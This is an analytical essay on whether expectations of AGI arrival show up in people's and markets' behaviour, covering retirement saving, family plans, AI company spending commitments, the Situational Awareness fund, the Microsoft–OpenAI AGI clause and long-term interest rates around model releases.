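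Early retirement shows why it is risky to guess people's reasons from what they do. *More tech workers are retiring early* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes Jennifer Kerns, who left Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub in March at the age of 60. She had already been planning to retire, most of the managers above her had left, and her youngest child was about to outgrow the family's health insurance. AI had become the company's sole focus, which settled her decision. She thinks AI is a bubble that is going to burst, and she did not want to work with it. An observer might mistakenly think she retired to make the most of the last years before AGI.

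### Skipping pensions and hurrying to get rich

TBPN Digest's *Is the American dream obsolete?* (2026) reports that people at Anthropic skip contributions to their 401(k)s, the standard American workplace pension, because they believe AI will make retirement savings irrelevant. The digest doesn't name anyone or say how many people do this, so its report is very weak evidence.

Even if the claim is accurate, Anthropic's staff have a reason besides short AI timelines to skip pension contributions. By the digest's figures, the company's value rose from under $10 billion to $500 billion in a few years. If the company had issued no new shares, an employee's $50,000 of shares would have grown to about $2.5 million. A pension contribution is small compared with that, whatever happens with AI.

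The same digest describes people in Silicon Valley who respond to the same fear by treating the AI boom as their last chance to become rich before automation removes most ways of earning money. This only makes sense if money stays valuable after AGI makes work worthless. People who skip their pensions may expect AGI in the same year, but they expect it to make money matter less.

Some people are hurrying for reasons unrelated to AGI. Estate agents in San Francisco have urged people to buy homes before OpenAI and Anthropic sell shares to the public, which could create many new millionaires who want houses. One former startup founder moved into property because he expected this new wealth to start a boom. AI prompted his career change, but the move would have been right even if AGI were 50 years away, provided the share sales went well. The digest also found that a popular quotation about the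 last chance to build wealth, attributed to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was fabricated.

Elon Musk made the best-known argument against saving when he said on a podcast that if his predictions about AI are true, "saving for retirement will be irrelevant." Business Insider's *Trust AI enough to bet your retirement?* asked newsletter readers about this, and roughly 94% of the 200 or so who replied said they would stick to their savings plans. Readers of a business newsletter are probably keener savers than most people. The article also didn't ask when they expected AGI, and someone could expect it by 2030 without trusting it, or its owners, to pay for their old age.

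Individual accounts describe smaller changes than Musk's remark would suggest. In the forum thread about AI timelines, a programmer who had lived frugally to retire early now spends more. But this person had also taken time off during the pandemic and found that not working didn't suit them, which is a separate reason not to retire early. Another contributor still planned to save enough to retire early, because having the money would make them less anxious, but was spending a little more freely on fun. They were planning a trip to Thailand and thought AI had influenced that slightly.

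Several people in the thread were saving for the outcome in which money would matter most to them. One kept a broad index fund in case AI turned out to be safe, governments paid little or no basic income, and shares still earned a return. The Indian doctor reasoned similarly that a sudden arrival of AGI would either fix everything or kill everyone, making savings useless, but a slow one could bring years of unemployment in which savings would be essential. The doctor prepared for the slow arrival despite thinking it less likely than not.

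Some advice also treats short timelines as a reason to save more. *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI* argues that $1,000 saved today might become $1 million by 2040, when there will be much better things to buy. That would take a return of about 64% a year for 14 years, far more than investors normally earn. The author also thinks it is very unclear whether capital will still be worth anything. The Future of Life Institute's *How to Prepare for AGI (with Benjamin Todd)* (2025) includes a segment called "Save more money", along with Todd's suggestions about skills, personal networks and citizenship.

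Even people who expect to need their money within five years can lose by stopping pension contributions entirely if that means giving up an employer match. If an American worker puts in $1,000 and the employer matches it, taking the money out early usually means paying income tax and a 10% penalty. That still leaves $1,800 after the penalty and before income tax, as long as the worker has stayed long enough to keep the employer's share.

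#### What workers in general expect to save

The best survey evidence on AI and saving comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston. *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations* (Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler, 2026) uses a nationally representative panel of about 1,300 heads of American households, surveyed in December 2024 and December 2025. Respondents with jobs reported whether they expected to save a smaller share of their earnings over the next year.

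Chapleau and colleagues found that workers who worried about losing their job to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely than others to expect to save less, after adjusting for income, age, recent saving and many other differences. Economists would normally expect people who fear for their jobs to save more, to protect themselves.

Money trouble is a more likely explanation for this result than people who fear AI giving up on the future. Workers who could no longer afford what they had bought the year before were about twice as likely as those worried about AI to expect a fall in their saving. When the researchers included this loss of buying power in their analysis, the effect of worry about AI became slightly smaller and less certain. Some workers worried about AI may already have been short of money or expected to be soon.

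The number of workers who feared losing their own job to AI was also small, at about 10% of respondents in December 2025, or at most 130 people. Fear of losing a job is also a poor measure of AGI timelines, because a customer-service worker who thinks AGI is impossible can still expect a chatbot to replace them next year, and a researcher at an AI laboratory who expects AGI in two years can feel secure until then.

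### A retirement example

Imagine someone 30 years from retirement who thinks AGI is 2 to 20 years away. The lognormal curve used earlier gives AGI a 96% chance of arriving before they retire. They think that AGI, if it comes, has a 20% chance of making their savings useless and a 20% chance of tripling their value. Otherwise their savings will be worth the same as without AGI. The expected payoff, compared with an ordinary future, is

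1 − 0.96 × 0.2 + 0.96 × 0.2 × 2 = 1.19.

The first subtraction removes the savings that become useless, and the addition counts the two extra units that each saved unit gains when its value triples. So although this person is almost certain that AGI will arrive before they retire, the expected value of their savings is about 19% higher than in an ordinary future.

Let P be the chance of AGI before retirement, and suppose AGI would make savings useless with probability u and triple them with probability t. If savings pay 1 without AGI, their expected payoff is 1 + P(2t − u). An earlier AGI date raises P, which makes the expected gain or loss larger, but only t and u determine whether it is a gain or a loss.

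| Chance of AGI within 30 years | Savings become useless | Savings triple | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 20% | 20% | 1.19 |
| 50% | 20% | 20% | 1.10 |
| 96% | 30% | 10% | 0.90 |

Two people with the same timelines can therefore disagree about whether saving has become more or less worthwhile, as the first and last rows show. Nobody has good evidence for either set of outcome probabilities.

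A payoff of 1.19 would not settle how much to save, even if everyone agreed on it, because an extra dollar matters less to someone who is already rich. Economists often assume that when a person has three times as much money, each further dollar is worth a third as much to them. Under that assumption, a saved dollar that triples does no more good than one that grows normally. The value of saving one more dollar therefore falls to 0.81 of its usual level, because the dollar is useless in 19% of futures and does as much good as usual in the rest.

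On that assumption, the person should save a little less, even though the expected payoff has gone up. In a simplified life with one period of work, one of retirement, no interest and no other income, someone who would normally save half of what they earn should now save about 45%, so the calculation doesn't support giving up saving altogether.

If AGI made the world rich, governments or AI companies might give everyone a generous income, which would further reduce the value of saving. But AGI could also make savings more valuable by taking away wages. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Todd describes a hypothetical scenario from Epoch AI in which AI goes from doing 10% of tasks to doing all of them by around the early 2030s. Human wages rise tenfold, keep growing for several years after full automation and then start to crash. If AI never takes over the last 1% of tasks, wages keep rising indefinitely.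 Workers would need much larger savings if wages crashed than if they kept rising, even though AI becomes extremely capable on much the same schedule in both cases.

### Having children earlier, later or not at all

In online discussions, people who worry about AI give sincere but conflicting accounts of their family plans. Some have ruled out children because they expect AI to kill everyone before a child could grow up. Others want to wait until the world is safer, or because medicine may soon let parents prevent more diseases. A few see a reason to start sooner, since they would rather have some years with a child than none. The Indian doctor fully intended to marry and have children despite thinking the children would probably not live past childhood, reasoning that even a short life can be worth living.

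Parents' beliefs about the danger of AGI matter far more here than their timelines. On the "2 to 20 years" curve, AGI has about an 88% chance of arriving before a baby born today turns 18. If a couple on that timeline think AGI has a 5% chance of killing everyone, their estimates imply at most about a 4% chance that it kills their child before age 18. For a couple with the same timeline who put the danger at 60%, the figure is at most about 53%.

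People who reply to these accounts often point out that parents have always had children without knowing what world the children would grow up in. For most of history, around half of all children died before adulthood. Others object that those parents had little choice about the danger, whereas people today would be choosing to have a child they expect to die young. A better forecast would not resolve this disagreement, because it is a moral one.

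Waiting also carries risks. A 37-year-old woman who puts off having a child until the future of AI is clearer may find in 2034 that it is no clearer and that she can no longer conceive. Swissinfo's *Swiss birth rate hits all-time low as new challenge looms* makes the same point about postponement in general, that each delay makes it more likely that time will run out. People who are unsure when AGI will arrive therefore have a strong reason to choose a plan they would be content with if it came late.

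Demographers have begun to discuss AI, mainly out of concern about jobs. Swissinfo reports that Switzerland's fertility rate has fallen to 1.29 children per woman, and quotes the Finnish demographer Anna Rotkirch warning that AI could hurt young middle-class adults financially. It also cites research that found employment among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by around 16%. But birth rates in most countries have been declining steadily for years, and Swissinfo finds no sudden drop because of AI.

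Worries about work could plausibly affect births. In a 2026 survey by UNFPA, the United Nations' population agency, people named financial security, stable employment and emotional readiness as the most important conditions for becoming parents. Adsera (2025) suggests other ways AI may influence fertility, such as algorithms that set workers' shifts and technology that lets more people work from home. All of these effects could occur without AGI, and couples could respond to them without ever thinking about AGI timelines.

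### Experiments that change the date

To find out whether AGI timelines change behaviour, researchers would need to shift when people expect AGI to arrive and keep everything else the same. No known survey or experiment has done this for saving or having children.

The closest attempt is an experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, summarised in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). They randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to cause job losses, with the date given as 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth, a control group, got no date.

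According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), Menon and Zhang's March 2024 survey covered when people expected AI to automate their own job and other people's, how worried they were, and which policies they supported. Groups that read about shorter timelines were not generally more worried or more supportive of job retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. Only the group that read about 2060 was significantly more worried about losing jobs than the control group. Menon and Zhang suggest that a distant date may have seemed more believable.

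If that explanation is right, the experiment mostly showed that people don't believe a paragraph about AI in 2026. It is less informative about someone in San Francisco who has concluded after years of reading that AGI is close. The experiment could also have missed small effects. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 8 percentage points on a yes-or-no question, but not one of 2 or 3.

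*AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a newer experiment registered in June 2026, comes closer to measuring behaviour. The researchers planned to show people different videos and information about AI, then see whether they signed up to learn new skills. They also planned to ask about jobs, income, regulation and taxes, but their list of main outcomes doesn't include saving or children.

Researchers could follow a group of AI workers who already take AGI seriously, asking them every few months for the year by which they see a 50% chance of AGI, how likely they think it is to go badly, and how much they put into their pensions. When a new report changed some people's dates but not others', as the METR report on research at Anthropic did in November 2026, the researchers could check whether the people who changed their dates also changed their pension contributions. They would also need to record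 share prices and pay rises, because a good year for AI companies could both shorten employees' timelines and make them richer.

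## Investment, contracts and market prices as evidence of belief

Companies and investors put far more money into AI than any household puts into its pension, and they often have to disclose the amounts. But an investment shows only that the investor thought it was worth the price. Someone who would get back 20 times their money if AGI arrived within ten years, and lose everything otherwise, breaks even at a 5% chance, so they could invest a fortune while thinking that AGI will probably take much longer.

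Most investments in AI can pay off without AGI. A data centre, for example, earns money if lawyers and programmers want to use today's kind of AI. Better evidence of beliefs about AGI comes from contracts whose terms depend on it, and from the prices of assets that have little to do with AI sales, such as government bonds.

### What Anthropic's $895 billion can show

In November 2026, Fortune reported that Anthropic had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments in a securities filing, mostly for computing and infrastructure. These commitments stretch over many years and equal about 14 times the company's annualised revenue in September. For comparison, all companies together are on course to invest $650 billion to $700 billion in AI infrastructure this year.

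Anthropic could meet these commitments without AGI. Equal instalments over ten years would come to about $90 billion a year, roughly 40% more than its annualised September revenue. Over five years they would come to $179 billion a year, and revenue would have to nearly triple to cover the payments alone. Most companies could not reasonably assume such growth, but Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $4 billion in July 2025 to more than $9 billion by January 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*, and to about $65 billion by September. A manager who expected a small part of that growth to continue could sign such contracts without any view about AGI. When Anthropic (2026) announced $65 billion of new funding in May, it said it would use some of the money to buy computing power "to meet growing demand for Claude".

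Large totals can also include money a company can avoid spending. InterCapital, an investment firm, describes a contract under which Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, up to $45 billion in all. Either side can leave with 90 days' notice, so at any moment Anthropic is committed to only about $3.75 billion.

Anthropic's commitment to buy cloud services from Amazon makes Amazon's investment in Anthropic safer. Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion, on top of an earlier $8 billion, and Anthropic promised to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over ten years. Amazon would therefore receive about three times as much in sales as it invests, although it has to build and run the data centres. Fortune (2019) described the same circular arrangement in Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI, some of which could return to Microsoft as cloud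 purchases.

A company's capital spending can understate its bet if, like OpenAI, it rents most of its computing and makes its main commitments through contracts. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*, reports that OpenAI had no debt and spent just $46 million in a quarter on capital investment. Yet in October 2025 it had agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business.

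Knowing how a company uses its computers would help in judging whether it expects AGI. It can serve today's customers without believing in AGI. A company that gave up current sales to use most of its computing power for automating AI research would show more confidence in a big advance, though better research also improves ordinary products.

Investors disagree even about ordinary demand for AI. *In AI, it's a tale of two diverging investor classes* (Hof, 2026) describes a week in October when venture capitalists kept funding AI companies while worries about excessive data-centre spending pushed down AI shares. A shareholder who sold that week may have thought AGI was far off, or only that Meta was spending too much on data centres.

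### A hedge fund built on short timelines

Few investors have tied their strategy to a short AGI timeline as openly as Leopold Aschenbrenner. In 2024 he wrote that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible" and founded the investment firm Situational Awareness. He describes the firm as AGI-focused, according to kiankyars (2026), a blogger who checked its websites and filings. Its first backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe.

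The fund has to report some of its holdings to the US securities regulator every quarter on Form 13F, which is easy to misread. At the end of March 2026 the reported total was $13.68 billion, according to *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026). But $8.46 billion of that, or 62%, was in put options on AI chip companies. Put options gain value when share prices fall, so most of the total was not a bet on rising AI shares. The puts don't show that Aschenbrenner had lost faith in AGI, since he may have wanted protection against a general fall in AI shares, or thought chip makers were overpriced compared with the energy and data-centre companies he owned.

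Beren (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI Fund Cut Its Reported Holdings 92% in One Quarter*, explains that the form counts an option at the full value of the shares it covers. A fund that paid $40 million for options on $389 million of shares would report $389 million. The form also leaves out cash, private stakes and short positions, which are bets against shares. Managers have 45 days after the quarter ends to file it, so the fund's report of $20.24 billion for June 30 was not due until mid-August, after Aschenbrenner had sold most of his publicly traded shares.

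Aschenbrenner sold because he had borrowed heavily. Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, reports that Aschenbrenner borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of capital in his bets on memory chips and data centres. With that much debt, a 20% to 25% fall in the shares wipes out the capital. In July, investors worried that companies were spending on AI infrastructure without clear returns, and memory-chip shares fell by 30%. Banks demanded more collateral, and Aschenbrenner sold shares to raise it, which pushed prices down further. He finally sold most of the fund's public portfolio to the hedge fund Citadel at more than 10% below market value, but kept its stake in Anthropic.

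The fund lost 65% in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year to September, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026), so it must have multiplied its investors' money by about 5.4 in the first half of the year (1.885 ÷ 0.35). Nobody's estimate of when AGI will arrive changed nearly as much in either direction. The gains and losses came from borrowing to buy shares in companies that prosper when data-centre spending grows, with or without AGI.

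Aschenbrenner still seems to believe in his strategy. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (2026) reports that by November he was exploring ways to rebuild the fund and borrow again. His clients' beliefs are harder to infer, since many may have invested only because they thought he was good at picking shares.

### The 2035 date and the ten-year fund

TBPN Digest's *Tech community converges on 2035 as AGI consensus date* (2025) suggests that people in technology settled on 2035 because it was convenient. The date was ten years away, the usual life of a venture capital fund. It was also close enough to sound serious without forcing anyone to change their life.

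The digest gives no data for this. Even the consensus is doubtful, since the most common answer in that month's Cerebral Valley poll was 2030. A simpler explanation for any cluster at 2035 is that people like round numbers, and 2035 was exactly a decade away in 2025. Andrej Karpathy, who is a researcher and not a venture capitalist, also implied 2035 with his estimate of "a decade away".

Fund managers have to sell their companies before the fund closes, so AGI in 2035 might not suit a fund that closes that year. A manager who hopes AGI will raise prices wants it, or at least wants buyers to expect it, a few years earlier. If the fund owns ordinary software companies, its manager might prefer AGI to arrive after the fund has closed, because it could make those companies' products obsolete.

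A survey could test the idea by asking investors both when they expect AGI and when their current fund ends, which no known poll has done. If fund life shapes their answers, managers whose funds end in 2030 should give earlier dates than those whose funds end in 2036, and managers should move their dates later when they raise a new fund. Hedge fund managers shouldn't show this pattern, because their investors can usually withdraw money much sooner. If managers name 2035 regardless of when their fund ends, a preference for round numbers is the better explanation.

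### The Microsoft–OpenAI AGI clause

For almost seven years, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended partly on whether AGI existed. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the terms changed.

| Date | How the companies would recognise AGI | What would change |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board would decide | Microsoft could lose access to new technology |
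| 2023 | OpenAI has systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit | Microsoft could lose access to new technology |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and an independent expert panel verifies it | Payments to Microsoft and some of its exclusive rights would end |
| April 2026 | No test | Nothing |

In 2019, OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The deal excluded AGI itself. The Information reports that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. If Microsoft saw a 1% chance of losing rights worth $10 billion, the exclusion would have had an expected cost of $100 million. At a 30% chance, the expected cost would have been $3 billion, enough to justify a long negotiation.

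The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter is too vague to settle a dispute over billions of dollars. The 2023 agreement was more concrete, treating AGI as achieved once OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. But profit is a poor measure of intelligence. Under this test, a system that could do every scientist's job would not count as AGI if OpenAI sold it at cost, while a much simpler chatbot might count if it brought in enough advertising revenue.

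Microsoft (2025) announced in October 2025 that an independent panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Until the panel verified AGI, OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end at that point or in 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would run through 2032 and now included models made after AGI.

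The companies therefore had opposite interests in the panel's decision. Suppose OpenAI had $50 billion a year in revenue and owed Microsoft a fifth of it. A decision one year earlier would have saved OpenAI $10 billion, at Microsoft's expense. A company in OpenAI's position would want a loose definition of AGI and one in Microsoft's position would want a strict one, even if both expected the same technology.

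In April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI dropped the AGI clause. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI would make revenue payments through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps a licence through 2032, but OpenAI can now sell its products through any cloud provider. Willison and The Decoder both conclude that the clause no longer applies. In November 2025, Cerebral Valley guests had predicted when the panel would declare AGI, but the companies no longer need that ruling.

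Dropping the clause doesn't show that either company now expects AGI sooner or later than before. They may have thought AGI was close enough for the clause to cause an expensive fight, or OpenAI may have wanted to work with other cloud providers, which required new terms whatever anyone thought about AGI. Microsoft's decision in 2025 to secure rights to models made after AGI is better evidence. It shows the company took the possibility of AGI by 2032 seriously enough to negotiate over it, though even a small chance would have justified that.

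### Why expecting AGI should raise interest rates

Long-term interest rates could reveal the expectations of a far larger group than AI investors. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in an essay written soon after the end of 2022 that if investors expected transformative AI soon, real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) would be much higher. By transformative AI they mean technology that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Their argument starts from a standard equation in economics:

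r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience, g is expected growth in consumption, and θ is how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. When θ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who spends twice as much.

A person who spends $100,000 this year and expects to spend $110,000 next year will value an extra dollar less next year, because they will be richer. With θ at 1, they need about $1.10 back next year for lending a dollar today. If they are also impatient, with ρ at 1%, they need about $1.11, a real interest rate of 11%. If they expected their spending to grow by only 2%, they would accept 3%. Chow and colleagues use a more extreme case, growth of 30% a year, which implies a rate of 31%.

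The effect depends on how long the loan lasts. Suppose everyone is certain that consumption will grow by 2% a year for ten years and then 10% for the next twenty. The ten-year rate stays at 3%, but growth over thirty years averages 7.3%, so the thirty-year rate is 8.3%. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) overlooks this when it calls a one-year real rate of 1.2% "utterly at odds" with AGI in the next 20 years. A one-year rate depends on what people expect over the next year, so it can't rule out AGI in 2035. The same paper's thirty-year rate, 1.6%, is much better evidence.

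#### Why expected catastrophe has the same effect

People who expect to die soon also have less reason to save, so the risk of extinction adds to ρ. If there is a 5% chance each year that everyone dies, a lender needs about five percentage points more interest to break even. In an extreme example from Chow and colleagues, humanity has a 50% chance of surviving the next year. A lender would then need 100% interest, because there is only a 50% chance that anyone will be alive to use the repayment.

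Some evidence suggests that people invest more in their future when they expect to live longer. Chow and colleagues cite research on people who carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years. Those who learned this early were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy.

But expecting a disaster that leaves people alive and poor lowers interest rates, because people save more to prepare for it. Workers who feared that AGI would cause mass unemployment would have good reason to save. The equation therefore predicts higher rates if people expect abundance or extinction, but not if they mainly expect to lose their jobs.

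#### What rates would have looked like

To allow for uncertainty, Chow and colleagues built a model in which transformative AI has some chance of arriving each year. When it arrives, it has a 15% chance of causing extinction and otherwise raises growth to 30% a year. In the model, the thirty-year real interest rate is 2.8% without transformative AI, and the table shows how much higher it would be under different timelines.

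| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the thirty-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 percentage points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

The actual rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%, and real rates in the paper's data had never exceeded 5%. The last two rows correspond to medians of ten and five years at the time. Someone who gives "2 to 20 years" has a median of about six years on the lognormal curve used earlier. If most investors had agreed with that person, the model would have predicted a real rate above 9%. The actual rate was far lower, so most investors either disagreed or didn't trade on that view.

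The test is much weaker for longer timelines. If investors saw a 10% chance of AGI by 2043, the rate would rise by only half a percentage point, too little to distinguish from the effects of other causes. The thirty-year real rate rose by two percentage points in 2022, which Chow and colleagues attribute mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. A similar rise today would not by itself show that investors expect AGI.

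Interest rates still did not reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations in March 2026, when Basil Halperin discussed why in an interview published by the Mercatus Center as *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

### Objections to the interest-rate argument

Interest rates might stay low because few investors believe in short timelines. Prices roughly reflect an average of investors' views weighted by their wealth. If investors with 5% of the wealth thought the right rate was 12% and everyone else thought it was 2%, the average would be only 2.5%. Low rates would then show that investors with most of the wealth doubt AGI is close, but would reveal little about what people in Silicon Valley believe.

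Chow and colleagues reply that people who know better have a strong incentive to correct the price. Existing bonds lose value when interest rates rise, so anyone who expects higher rates can profit by betting against government bonds. They estimate that if long-term rates rose by three percentage points, people who had made that bet would gain at least $1 trillion in the US Treasury market alone. They think sophisticated investors are unlikely to pass up so much money.

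That reply assumes that believers have enough money and can wait. Private investors held about $17 trillion of US government bonds when Chow and colleagues wrote. Situational Awareness had $45 billion at its height, about 0.3% of that amount. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that prices could move against a believer before they correct, and Aschenbrenner's experience shows how quickly that can end a leveraged bet. A bet against bonds also pays nothing if AI kills everyone before other investors change their minds, though Chow and colleagues think this would require both a very sudden takeover and very inattentive investors.

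Borrowing limits may also keep rates low. A 25-year-old who expects AGI to make them rich in 2032 might want to spend some of that wealth now, but banks won't lend against that expectation. People with savings can spend more without borrowing by buying fewer bonds, which also pushes rates up, and their choices affect rates more because they own most of the wealth. But large pension funds and central banks hold bonds for reasons that have little to do with their staff's views on AI.

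The most serious objection is that AGI might enrich only a few people. If most people expect little benefit, they have no reason to save less. Chow and colleagues argue that those few would own so much wealth that their choices would largely determine the interest rate, and that growth of 30% a year could hardly happen without benefiting the wider economy.

Caleb Maresca, an economist, has since built a model with the opposite result. In the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The simple equation would put the rate at 12%. In Maresca's model, the extra return for owning shares instead of safe assets rises from 6% to over 20%. If the gains from AGI go to shareholders while other people risk losing their wages, the people at risk find safe bonds more attractive. Maresca's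 earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), examined how a race to own capital before AGI arrives could push rates up. Economists' predictions about interest rates therefore depend heavily on who they assume will own the AI.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) also objects that the effect of economic growth on saving depends on the kind of growth. If AGI mostly made more of what people already buy, an extra dollar would become less valuable to them as they got richer. If it brought treatments for ageing that nobody can buy today, people might want to save more to afford them.

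### Bond yields when new models come out

Low interest rates have many possible causes, so economists have looked at how rates change when news about AI arrives. In the July 2026 version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (first released in 2025), Andrews and Farboodi studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They looked at the yields on US government bonds, which are the returns investors get if they buy a bond at its current price and hold it until it matures.

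According to the equation, yields should rise if faster AI progress makes investors expect abundance or extinction. Instead, they fell, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and the decline lasted for about six weeks after a model's release. Yields usually began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside experts had already seen some of the models.

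Bond yields move for many reasons, so Andrews and Farboodi compared these falls with yield changes around 5,000 sets of random dates, each with the same number of dates per year as the real releases. From 15 trading days before a release to 15 after, chance alone would produce changes as large as the real ones about 4% of the time, after adjusting for testing many bonds at once. With 30 days on each side, the figure was 13%, too high to rule out luck.

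To divide the releases by what they revealed about progress, Andrews and Farboodi checked whether the median date for AGI on Metaculus moved earlier or later around each one. Yields fell significantly around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier and barely changed around the 13 where it moved later. The falls remained after Andrews and Farboodi dropped any single release and controlled for economic news, though some became statistically insignificant when they dropped two or three.

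Andrews and Farboodi found falling yields in an earlier version of the study, which covered only releases in 2023 and 2024. Yields again fell after faster-than-expected progress in the 2025 data, which makes it less likely that the original result was a fluke.

#### What the falling yields might mean

Taken literally, the simplest model implies that good news about AI makes investors more pessimistic about growth or makes them think extreme outcomes are less likely. With θ set to 2, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.049 percentage points a year. Alternatively, it lowered the yearly chance of extinction or a world without scarcity by 0.098 percentage points. If the effects lasted and added up, 30 releases would have cut expected growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. Investors are unlikely to have become so pessimistic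 while investing heavily in AI. Either the effects fade after the six weeks they measured, or the simplest model is wrong.

Several other explanations are consistent with investors expecting faster growth. Good news about AI may shift wealth to shareholders, as in Maresca's model, and leave buyers of safe bonds relatively worse off. Wealthy households that profit from AI may save much of their gains and buy more bonds. The investment manager PIMCO also thinks AI could lower interest rates for some years by increasing saving, even if it raises growth in the long run.

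The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, written with the economists Howard Kung and James Paron, offers another explanation. Faster growth would raise tax revenue, which would make US government bonds safer and let the government borrow more cheaply. If investors thought the government had become less likely to default, insurance against default should have become cheaper, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in its price. Their result counts against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a government can also reduce the real value of its debt through inflation.

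The kind of model also seems to matter. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) compared releases of models that anyone can download with those of models that companies keep to themselves. Yields fell around the closed releases, which include most of the famous ones, but rose around the open ones. This could be because investors expect open models to spread the gains widely and closed models to concentrate them, though the releases also differ in other ways, including which companies made them.

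These results make it harder to use low interest rates as evidence of long timelines. That argument assumes that expecting AGI pushes rates up, but news of faster progress has mostly coincided with lower rates. The results also suggest that bond investors pay attention to AI, though a change in yields doesn't show which year they expect AGI. A more direct test would be to ask bond traders for their AGI dates before and after a major release, then check whether those who changed their dates also changed what they bought.
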